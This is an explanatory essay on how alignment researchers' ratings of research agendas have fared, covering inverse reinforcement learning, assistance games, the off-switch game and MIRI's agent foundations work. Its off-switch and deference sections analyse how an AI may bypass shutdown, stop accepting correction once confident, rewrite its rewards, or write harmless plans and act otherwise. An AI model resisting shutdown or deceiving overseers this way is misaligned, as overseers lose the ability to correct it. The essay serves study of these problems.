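# How Alignment Researchers' Judgments of Research Agendas Have Held Up

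## What it means to judge a research agenda well

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. A system may do well on every test its makers think of and still behave badly in situations they did not anticipate. Most current work concerns language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants that write, program and carry out long tasks. A reward function assigns a number to what a system does, and training adjusts the system to earn higher numbers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

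A research agenda is a program of connected work with a stated problem, a method and a reason to think the method will make AI safer. Six agendas are old enough and well enough documented to compare what people expected with what happened. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from a person's behavior the reward function they seem to be pursuing. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human evaluator would believe. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, are small networks that rewrite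 a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

Several groups judge research agendas. Funders, mostly foundations and grant committees, decide which agendas get money. Paper reviewers at machine learning conferences decide which results appear in the main venues, though they see one paper at a time and seldom the agenda behind it. Senior researchers write critiques, and some estimate the probability that an agenda will succeed. Readers of the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, websites where much of the field's work first appears, vote on posts and debate them in the comments. A judgment counts as an early rating if someone recorded it before the agenda's main results were in. These ratings are hard to compare because the raters answer different questions. For example, a reviewer asks whether a proof holds, while a funder asks whether another two years of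 the work would be worth the money.

### Why the record matters

Accurate ratings of research agendas matter in any young field because money and careers follow them. They matter in alignment for the further reason that some of its most prominent plans rely on AI to do alignment research that people then check. In March 2022, Jan Leike proposed on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product," an AI aligned well enough to help align its more capable successors. The next year, OpenAI formed a team around this idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), the team had four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI, and planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at a human level, then hand it the rest of the problem.

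Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defended a plan of this kind by arguing that an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the automated researcher, which would then help them finish the work faster. Parts of the plan are already under way. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents devised training methods against ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (flattering the user). The agents' best method scored higher on safety measures than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked in a model four and a half times larger.

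Someone still has to decide which research by machines to believe. We can't easily know in advance how well people will do this, but we have a record of how well they have judged one another's research. Carlsmith noticed that the two are related. People disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a target like "the level of top human experts" raises the question of whose opinion sets the level.

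### Is checking easier than producing?

These plans assume that checking whether a piece of work is good (verification) is easier than producing it (generation). Leike (2022) gathered the evidence for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Computer science has a formal version of the claim. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, P is the class it can solve quickly, and most experts believe NP is larger. Outside computer science, spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level, shoppers compare phones they could not build, and companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working.

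Leike admitted that research is hard to evaluate, since government funding agencies have few tools for telling good work from bad. His evidence came from an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write, while four reviews at three hours each take twelve. Even so, the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. If a conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²), so the reviewers beat chance by around fifteen points. Twelve hours of review therefore provides some signal, but two committees can agree and both be wrong, and Leike left open whether the accepted papers advance human knowledge.

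Leike had another argument, which does not depend on examples. If alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, a person who found a solution could not convince anybody else of it. The field would have to wait for everyone to have the same ideas, as Leike (2023) told researchers in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Human-run alignment research would face this problem too, so it is not a specific objection to using AI. A critic had already answered this in the discussion of the 2022 proposal, arguing that the more likely danger is that people convince one another too easily, because informal arguments can look good and hide flaws. There are many examples in cryptography and the history of philosophy.

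In the same discussion, Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or will at least accept no bad ones. He thought this was unlikely. If it were true, plain RLHF would in principle be enough to train the automated researcher, since human approval would be safe to train on. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was optimistic about this one. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming a bug that an assistant has pointed out is much easier. In one OpenAI experiment, people who read critiques written by a model found 50% more flaws than people working alone. Leike considered it an open question how people would know when to trust the assistant.

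The strong claim also treats accepting a bad proposal as more dangerous than rejecting a good one. Leike reasoned that rejecting a good proposal does little harm because more computing power will produce more proposals. But in human research, if funders turn down a good agenda in its first year, there may be nobody else to propose it again.

In late 2022, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued against the general principle that checking is easier than producing, using an example from computability theory. A program halts if it eventually finishes. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop. Verifying that an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every program. Wentworth thought the usual intuition came from looking only at NP, which by definition contains problems whose solutions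 are easy to check. The theory then supports only the modest claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to found the work on human feedback, debate and eliciting latent knowledge, replied that the intuition comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. He argued that the halting example depends on borderline cases. Suppose a customer wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make it twelve inches. Checking the height would take precise instruments only if the pile were something like 6.0000001 inches, and the customer could then ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject one whose halting depends on a deep question in mathematics.

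Wentworth did not think that sending things back would help against an adversary, who would look for cases that fool the checker without seeming borderline. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers need not catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that hardly anyone would feel competent to write papers either. He asked for a concrete counterexample, a security flaw in software that a person struggles to confirm even after someone explains it. He had looked at entries from a contest for programs with deliberately hidden malicious behavior and found that laypeople could recognize the trick quickly when shown it. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples if they existed, and that juries are unreliable even though they hear both sides explained.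 They did not resolve the disagreement. Another commenter raised what seems the most awkward point for Christiano, which is that a user wants to know that no flaws remain, and confirming individual flaws, though easy, cannot establish that.

Christiano's remedy has a drawback when applied to research. A funder who declines every agenda that isn't plainly sound will back few bad ones, but will also turn away early work on questions that nobody yet knows how to state clearly. Much of the alignment research in the 2010s was work of this kind.

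In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) later applied the argument to household objects. He argued that researching a random object in depth, such as a chair or a keyboard, will usually show that it is bad in some way the buyer never noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. Wentworth expected delegated alignment work to go wrong in the same way, since the people delegating do not know what to look for, though he still saw a real chance that handing most of the work to AI would succeed. One researcher replied that the essay refutes a claim nobody needs, because the relevant claim is that noticing what is wrong with a refrigerator is easier than designing a better one from scratch.

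Both replies seem right, but about different uses of a rating. A rater choosing between two agendas only needs to know which is better. People who rely on an agenda to keep a powerful system safe need to know that it has no fatal flaw, and Wentworth's keyboard example is the better guide for that. Neither man used alignment researchers' actual record as judges to settle the question, although a commenter on Wentworth's essay remarked that human debate about alignment is the closest thing we can observe to AIs debating it.

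### Three kinds of research

Some kinds of research are much harder to check than others. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In metric-driven work, which he calls "number go up", the main question is whether some well-defined quantity improved. Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on its tests is an example from alignment. In normal science, evaluators ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data. These questions are fuzzier, but further experiments can expose bad answers. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this category, where proofs play that role. In conceptual research, people think and argue, but no experiment or proof shows who was right. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, and he thinks humanity has a weak record of judging such work.

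This scheme sorts research by the tools available for judging it, regardless of the talent it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great feat of conceptual thinking, but it counts as normal science here because mathematics and observation could test it. Carlsmith lists as conceptual the original debate proposal, the work on eliciting latent knowledge, and a 2016 formalization of reasoning under logical uncertainty, which belongs to agent foundations. Some conceptual ideas became testable as models improved, so the category depends on whether a test was available when somebody had to decide.

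A critic doubted that normal science is as safe as this suggests, and gave an example involving neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some published figures put the time cells take to reabsorb them near one millisecond, and others near ten. The critic said the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells. If so, repeating the experiment would give the same number each time without exposing the mistake. Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests this explanation, further experiments can test it. The critic disagreed, and returned to a problem raised in the debate over software. An evaluator can usually check a missing idea once someone names it, but cannot check that nothing is missing.

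Leike's view of conceptual work is close to Carlsmith's, even though he argues that alignment research is easy to evaluate. Leike wrote that the best available measure of conceptual progress is whether other researchers believe in it, and that the community "largely disagrees" about whether any given piece counts as progress. His optimism therefore applies mainly to research with a metric or an experiment. By January 2026 he could name several areas of alignment with usable metrics. But in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reported that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which he says include automated alignment research.

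### Four tests

"Was the rating right?" is too loose a question to answer, because an agenda can succeed in one respect and disappoint in another. Four tests pull the possibilities apart:

1. Were the results correct? Theorems should survive scrutiny, and experiments should replicate.
2. Did critics foresee the obstacles? This tests the raters more than the agenda. It asks whether the difficulty that slowed the work appears in a critique from before the difficulty arose.
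3. Did people use the work? Developers may have built it into their systems, or other researchers may have built on it.
4. Does the work make very capable AI safer? This is the purpose of the whole field.

A judgment can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another, as a hypothetical agenda shows. Suppose that in 2018 a group proposes "plan review", in which a model must write out a plan before it acts, and a second model, trained on human judgments, blocks any plan that looks dangerous. One reviewer recommends a grant because the pilot experiments are sound and companies will want the method. A colleague recommends against it, predicting that a capable model will learn to write harmless plans and then do something else. By 2024, other laboratories have replicated the experiments and three companies use plan review in their products, but researchers have also found that after long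 training the written plans stop matching the actions. The first reviewer did well on correctness and use, while the second foresaw the obstacle. Whether the money was well spent depends on the fourth test, which neither reviewer can yet claim to have passed.

Nobody can yet judge the real agendas by their results, because the test is how they fare with systems whose work people can no longer follow. In January 2026 Leike described alignment as still "on easy mode", because researchers could read and understand what their models produced. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that no one has seen how current methods will fare at it. Models have become considerably more capable since Leike wrote, but there is still no case in which people had to depend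 on one of these agendas to control a system beyond their understanding, and then learned how it went.

Some people think this is too strict. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argued that existing models are already fairly smart and very well aligned, and that people can use them to monitor the next generation. If so, success today is some evidence about success later. We can use that evidence to forecast how an agenda will turn out, but not yet to score the agenda.

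Even when the outcome is clear, it might not be possible to tell which agenda deserved the credit. In an example from the discussion under Wentworth's essay, a hundred workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. The product fails after launch, and the worker who made the backup connector cannot tell whether that part was sound, because finding the faulty one would be a large and expensive project. If an AI developer someday relies on a dozen safety methods and something goes wrong, it will be similarly hard to judge the agendas behind them.

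### Traps in looking back

People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias particularly favors critics. If a long critique lists ten possible obstacles, a reader who knows which one mattered will find that paragraph prophetic and skim the other nine. Taking the rating from a text written at the time guards against distorted memories, but readers can still interpret that text too generously. It therefore matters how specific the warning was and what else the critic predicted.

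The choice of cases also biases the results. The six agendas here are famous partly because early raters liked them or because people argued about them for years. An agenda that every funder rejected in its first month probably produced no results and no retrospective. If it was a good one, the raters made a serious mistake that went unrecorded. A study of well-known agendas can therefore reveal praise for weak work much more easily than rejection of strong work.

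Ratings also affect the outcomes they predict. A large grant pays for researchers, whose papers then look like proof that the funder had good judgment. Refusing a grant can make an agenda fail for lack of money, and the failure then seems to justify the refusal. Critiques can have the opposite effect, because if researchers read a warning and fix the flaw, the predicted obstacle never appears and the critic looks mistaken. The third test, use, is the most vulnerable to these effects, since funding increases adoption more readily than it produces true theorems.

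Finally, an agenda can fail even when backing it was a good decision. Suppose a funder backs six independent agendas, judging that each has a one in ten chance of a very large benefit, and is exactly right about those chances. There is still a 53% chance that all six will fail (0.9⁶). With ten such agendas, the chance is 35%. It is therefore better to judge the funder by whether the odds and the size of the possible benefit justified the cost at the time than by the failures alone. That requires knowing what the funder believed the odds were, which a grant decision seldom states.

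## Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the problem in 1998. It later became one of the first ideas for aligning AI that people could program. A machine might learn what people want by watching them, even if nobody can write it down.

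### From behavior to reward

Suppose a program records a commuter who walks past a bakery each morning on the way to the office. The program first needs a model of the places the commuter could be, the moves available from each place, and where each move leads. It then computes the best route under a candidate reward function, such as one point for reaching the office and nothing for the bakery, and keeps the candidate if that route matches the one the commuter took. After testing many candidates, the program picks one of those it kept. It can use that reward function to plan in a different city, where copying the commuter's turns would be useless.

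Too many reward functions fit the observed behavior. Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. A reward of half a point for the bakery also fits, if stopping there would make the commuter late. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every route is then equally good. Early algorithms chose among these reward functions with a rule of thumb, such as preferring the one under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later algorithms assumed that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake.

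Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, doesn't change which outcomes the commuter prefers. Further observation can remove some of the rest, since a commuter who is early one day may stop at the bakery. The critics' main objection concerned an ambiguity that further observation can't remove.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in using plain IRL for alignment. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning learns to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of serving the person's reward function, even though it doesn't yet know what that function is. The second flaw is that IRL assumes people act as if no robot were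 there. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than someone who also shows it where the spare supplies are and explains what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. It starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from. At every step, both see the current state, choose actions, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, set by the human's reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to teach it, even though neither behavior is programmed in. Researchers now usually call these games "assistance games."

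An example from the paper shows why the human benefits from teaching. A human and a robot make office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ to the human while a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the human very slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two, for a reward of 1.04. But a robot that saw this would conclude only that θ is above one half, and would probably make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the reward from the human's own items drops by 0.04 to 1.00. The robot can then infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

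Finding the best strategies for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general. CIRL is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. This allows the game to be reduced to a problem for a single coordinator, who does not know θ and gives each player a rule to follow. The human's rule covers every possible value of θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent with some facts hidden. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible reward functions. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the reduced problem could still be very hard to solve.

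### The off-switch argument

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that uncertainty about the goal can instead give the machine a reason to allow shutdown. In the paper's model, the machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human veto it.

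Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine leaves its off switch alone and defers to a human who knows which case holds, the human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. That is 4 more than acting at once, even though the action has positive expected value, because the human's decision uses information the machine lacks.

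The argument works only if the machine is uncertain and the human is competent. The table covers different levels of the machine's confidence that the action is good, and includes a human who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Machine's confidence | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
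| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The machine still defers to the fallible human at 90% confidence, but at 99% it acts on its own. In this example, it defers only if the human is wrong less often than the machine's best guess would be. A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect human, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

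Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version and stated these conditions openly. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will ask too often and accomplish less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also named a limitation that later became central to the dispute, which is that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal in the game. If there were other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

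### The early ratings

Russell was the agenda's most prominent advocate. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI, but he also listed many unsolved problems, such as how to treat preferences that change over time.

The largest early endorsement came in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The grant page listed "value alignment", including IRL from text and video, first among possible research topics. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, welcomed the center in similar terms for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funded Russell. But Open Philanthropy's stated reasons were mostly about building a field. It thought a center at a major university would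 make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and would give the subject standing within computer science. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of.

None of these reasons depends on IRL being the right approach. Neither does the forecast that Open Philanthropy attached to the grant, a 50% chance that after two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Having a number is unusually helpful, but Berkeley staff reviewed the explanation before publication, so it is unlikely to include any doubts the funder had about the research.

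Technical readers were more divided, sometimes within a single text. Christiano called goal inference "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem", mainly because researchers could start building systems immediately. But he thought that even what he called the easy version of the problem was wide open. In that version, a program has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

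Christiano argued that a perfect model of a person's behavior lets a machine imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine must know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, so he considered the model of human error "the main affair". Existing models mostly treated behavior as rational choice plus random noise, which isn't how people behave. He expected IRL to work for driving from one place to another, where a simple model of error is roughly right, but to fail at designing a city or running a company unless researchers found new ideas.

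Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized a similar worry. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, so behavior alone rules out no reward function. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the observed behavior.

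For example, suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want money and misjudge the odds, or he may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. He may value buying tickets and act on that perfectly, or he may want to be poor and get every decision backwards. All four explanations predict the same purchases every week.

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that choosing the simplest of these explanations, as scientists usually would, does not help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The account in which the man wants the opposite and plans backwards is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. The accounts with a fixed routine or a love of buying tickets are likely to be shorter, because they need no description of which of his actions are mistakes. This part of the argument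 is less rigorous than the first, since program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense nobody has fully defined. They concluded that IRL needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

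Rohin Shah, then a student at Russell's center, tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases together with their rewards. In a December 2020 interview with Filan, he described experiments in small grid worlds with simulated people who were shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, or who discounted the future inconsistently. Without extra assumptions, acting on the learned rewards earned about zero on average, no better than acting on random ones. Assuming that people are nearly optimal, or giving the program the true rewards for half the tasks, improved only slightly on standard methods, and the neural network planner's errors cancelled much of the benefit. So Armstrong and Mindermann's obstacle appeared in practice, at least in toy worlds.

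Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, criticized the game itself while CIRL was new. Their write-up called CIRL substantial progress but described cases in which it fails. In each case, it fails because the machine interprets human choices as the moves of an ideal player, even when it has evidence that they are not. If a person cannot solve a puzzle without a hint and gives up, the machine concludes that the person never wanted to solve it. If the machine builds a house that conceals its own flaws and the buyer approves it, the machine concludes that the buyer likes being manipulated.

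Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a mistake in the machine's model of possible rewards can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the off-switch example, if a programmer forgets to include the −10 case, the machine is certain from the start and learns nothing from the human's veto. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on something like one small module that engineers could verify, rather than on an entire set of beliefs being right.

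MIRI's best-known objection is called "fully updated deference". A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to defer to people who know more about it, but an even better reason to study them until it has learned all it can, after which their vetoes are of no use to it. A commenter on MIRI's write-up had already suggested that the robot would eventually become confident enough to ignore the button. This corresponds to moving from the first row of the table above to the last.

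### The later verdicts

In 2022 Richard Ngo judged that Russell's proposal "almost entirely fails to address the core problems" he expected on realistic paths to very capable AI. He thought that specifying a learning rule that ends at the right goal was just as hard as specifying the goal, which made the uncertainty a distraction. He removed CIRL from his curriculum for people entering the field, where he had included it partly out of deference to academic opinion. Another reader said that almost everyone they knew in alignment was pessimistic about Russell's agenda, but admitted that their acquaintances might not be a fair sample. Ngo agreed that the pessimism was widespread and attributed it partly to Russell's unusual skepticism about deep learning.

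In October 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* brought the dispute to a wider audience. It described a hypothetical AI, built to serve human preferences, that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only which color that is. The example combines Carey's point with MIRI's to illustrate that an AI's uncertainty protects people only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers.

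Shah did not work on assistance games, but he defended them against most of these objections. He thought it acceptable for a machine that had actually learned what people want to stop obeying them, much as good parents don't obey a toddler who wishes them dead in a tantrum. He also thought that a machine with billions of years ahead of it would take its time learning human values. Spending a thousand years to learn one fact about them is worthwhile if there is more than a one in a million chance that the fact would double the value of the future. He worried, though, that the safety margin could be thin if the machine's model of human behavior was slightly wrong. At one point he estimated a chance of about 50% that the deference objection was fatal, and said that if there were no other problems, those odds would make the agenda obviously worth pursuing.

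This seems to answer the deference objection only for a machine that learns the right values. Another participant in the dispute explained that critics cared about deference because they expected value learning to go wrong, and had hoped that a machine willing to accept correction would keep people safe when it did. If the machine stops accepting correction when it finishes learning, it does so whether or not it learned correctly. Together with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, this is a strong case against relying on uncertainty alone, since a machine could observe people forever and grow confident in the wrong reward function.

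Shah worked on other things for a different reason. He found assistance games promising if very capable AI came from explicit planning or search, where engineers could write in the uncertainty about human goals. In deep learning, training searches over programs, and the program it finds does the reasoning. The safety argument applies only if that program keeps track of what people might want and narrows the possibilities by observing them. But training constrains only the program's behavior on the training examples. Many programs behave identically on those examples, only some of them reason like the robot in CIRL, and nobody knew how to make training pick one of those. Shah called assistance games "math poetry about what we want" because they describe a helpful machine exactly but don't explain how to build one.

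He had also changed his mind about IRL. As a new student, he believed that a superintelligent system would maximize some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one, and that the natural way to find that function was to infer it from behavior. By the Filan interview, he had rejected that reasoning. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from human behavior and then optimizing it perfectly would not work, and he would not bet on his own paper mattering for the alignment of very capable AI. He still considered assistance games a crisp account of what it means to help someone.

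Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both the CIRL and off-switch papers, described another change in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), a talk she gave while working on safety at Google DeepMind. A decade earlier, she had worried that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it could not tell that anyone valued it. Modern language models can readily predict that people would mind, but she now worried that developers had no reliable way to turn this knowledge into a training objective. Asking the model to judge is promising but unreliable. In one of her examples, a model rejected an unethical plan when asked to explain its answer but approved it when asked only for yes or no.

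### Where the work stands

The most ambitious recent test of assistance games comes from Russell and Dragan's group. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals.

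A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each location, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a person broke a misplaced block, AssistanceZero would often break the similar ones.

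Work by Laidlaw and colleagues answers the complaint that assistance games cannot scale beyond toy problems. It also supports part of Christiano's warning, because simulated humans that only maximized reward predicted real players badly. Combining planning with imitation of recorded human play gave better results. But the researchers did not have to separate people's values from their mistakes, since they assigned the goals and knew them exactly. They also left out a full comparison with RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in the game.

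They only sketch an approach for language models. One model would play a person with a task in mind, the assistant would talk with it without knowing the task, and another model would use the task description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the user would not earn it a high score. Other researchers have applied IRL to language models more directly, treating well-written text as expert behavior and inferring a reward function from it. RLHF itself learns a reward function from people's comparisons of outputs, so the broad idea of inferring rewards from human data is now common.

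The name "assistance games" has survived better than the original safety argument. The 2016 argument was that a machine uncertain about human wishes will let people switch it off. The Minecraft game has no off switch, and the assistant's errors affect only a few blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues still cite Russell's hope for controlling superintelligence, but the advantage they emphasize is that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive human raters. That could be valuable even if the off-switch argument fails. The approach also moves the difficulty to the judge and the task description, which must capture what the user really wants.

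Work on the shutdown problem continues under other names. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from an impossibility result about getting agents that simply maximize expected reward given their beliefs to accept correction. In its setup, an agent that shuts down earns no reward from then on, the agent can rewrite its future rewards to a high constant, and the programmed reward wrongly gives catastrophes a positive score. Such an agent has no reason to prefer shutdown, which is close to the problem Carey described eight years earlier.

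### The four tests

The agenda does well on correctness. Critics disputed the assumptions of the CIRL and off-switch theorems but not the proofs, and "The Off-Switch Game" stated its own main limitations. The Minecraft results show that the method can help real people.

The early critics also did well, and their warnings were too specific to seem right only in hindsight. Christiano said that modeling human error would be the hard part, Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of this, and Shah's experiments later encountered the same problem. The MIRI group and Carey identified the harm that a wrong model of people could do. But these critics did not mention that deep learning gives engineers little control over how the trained program reasons, which Shah later found to be the decisive obstacle. They also did not predict that language models would learn so much common sense about what people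 want from text, which removed one of Dragan's original reasons for the work.

IRL is an established method for tasks with narrow goals, but in 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues still described assistance games as a poorly studied way to train AI assistants. The center has had more influence through its people than through these methods. By 2024 Dragan and Shah both held senior safety positions at Google DeepMind, and Filan (2021) introduced Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, as an incoming professor at MIT. Open Philanthropy had said it was paying for the training of researchers, and in January 2021 it recommended a second five-year grant, which Good Ventures (2021), in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, lists at $11,955,246. Open Philanthropy's funding therefore looks better than the associated agenda, although some of these people might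 have entered the field anyway.

No one yet knows whether assistance games make very capable AI safer. The off-switch argument applies to a machine that chooses its actions based on an accurate but still uncertain belief about what people want. Developers cannot yet train a language model to work that way, or confirm that one does.

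## Agent foundations and the Open Philanthropy review

MIRI, whose researchers criticized assistance games, made its own agenda, agent foundations, its main work in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others had founded the organization in 2000, under a different name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003. In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried hard to assess the quality of the agent foundations work, and published much of what its reviewers thought.

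### A theory of ideal reasoning

The best-known mathematical definition of an ideal agent is AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. AIXI also treats the agent as separate from the world, which makes it a poor guide to a machine that people can unplug, copy or predict. MIRI wanted an equally complete description of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and was willing to ignore efficiency at first. In 2015 Nate Soares, its executive director, set what MIRI called a "very ambitious" goal of having that description by 2020.

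The agenda, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design, centered on four problems. The first was how a machine should learn about a world that contains it. The second, decision theory, was how an agent should choose when it may face copies of itself, or others who can predict it, so that its choice is tied to theirs. The third, logical uncertainty, was how an agent should treat claims that follow from what it already knows but would take too long to work out. The fourth, Vingean reflection, was how an agent can trust a successor with far more computing power without simulating all of its reasoning.

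Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, found it hard to pin down why solving the agent foundations problems would prevent a catastrophe. After many conversations with MIRI staff, he settled on this version of the argument. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and past some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so the right way to start is to develop that account. Dewey compared this to the case for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

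Soares thought this was a decent summary but changed the part about minor mistakes. He meant early choices that look small but cause trouble for decades, not that every bug would end the world. His example was the choice in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes in programs. He thought that if a careful team failed, the most likely reasons were that its AI did not work, or that the AI was obviously misaligned and the team could not fix it in time.

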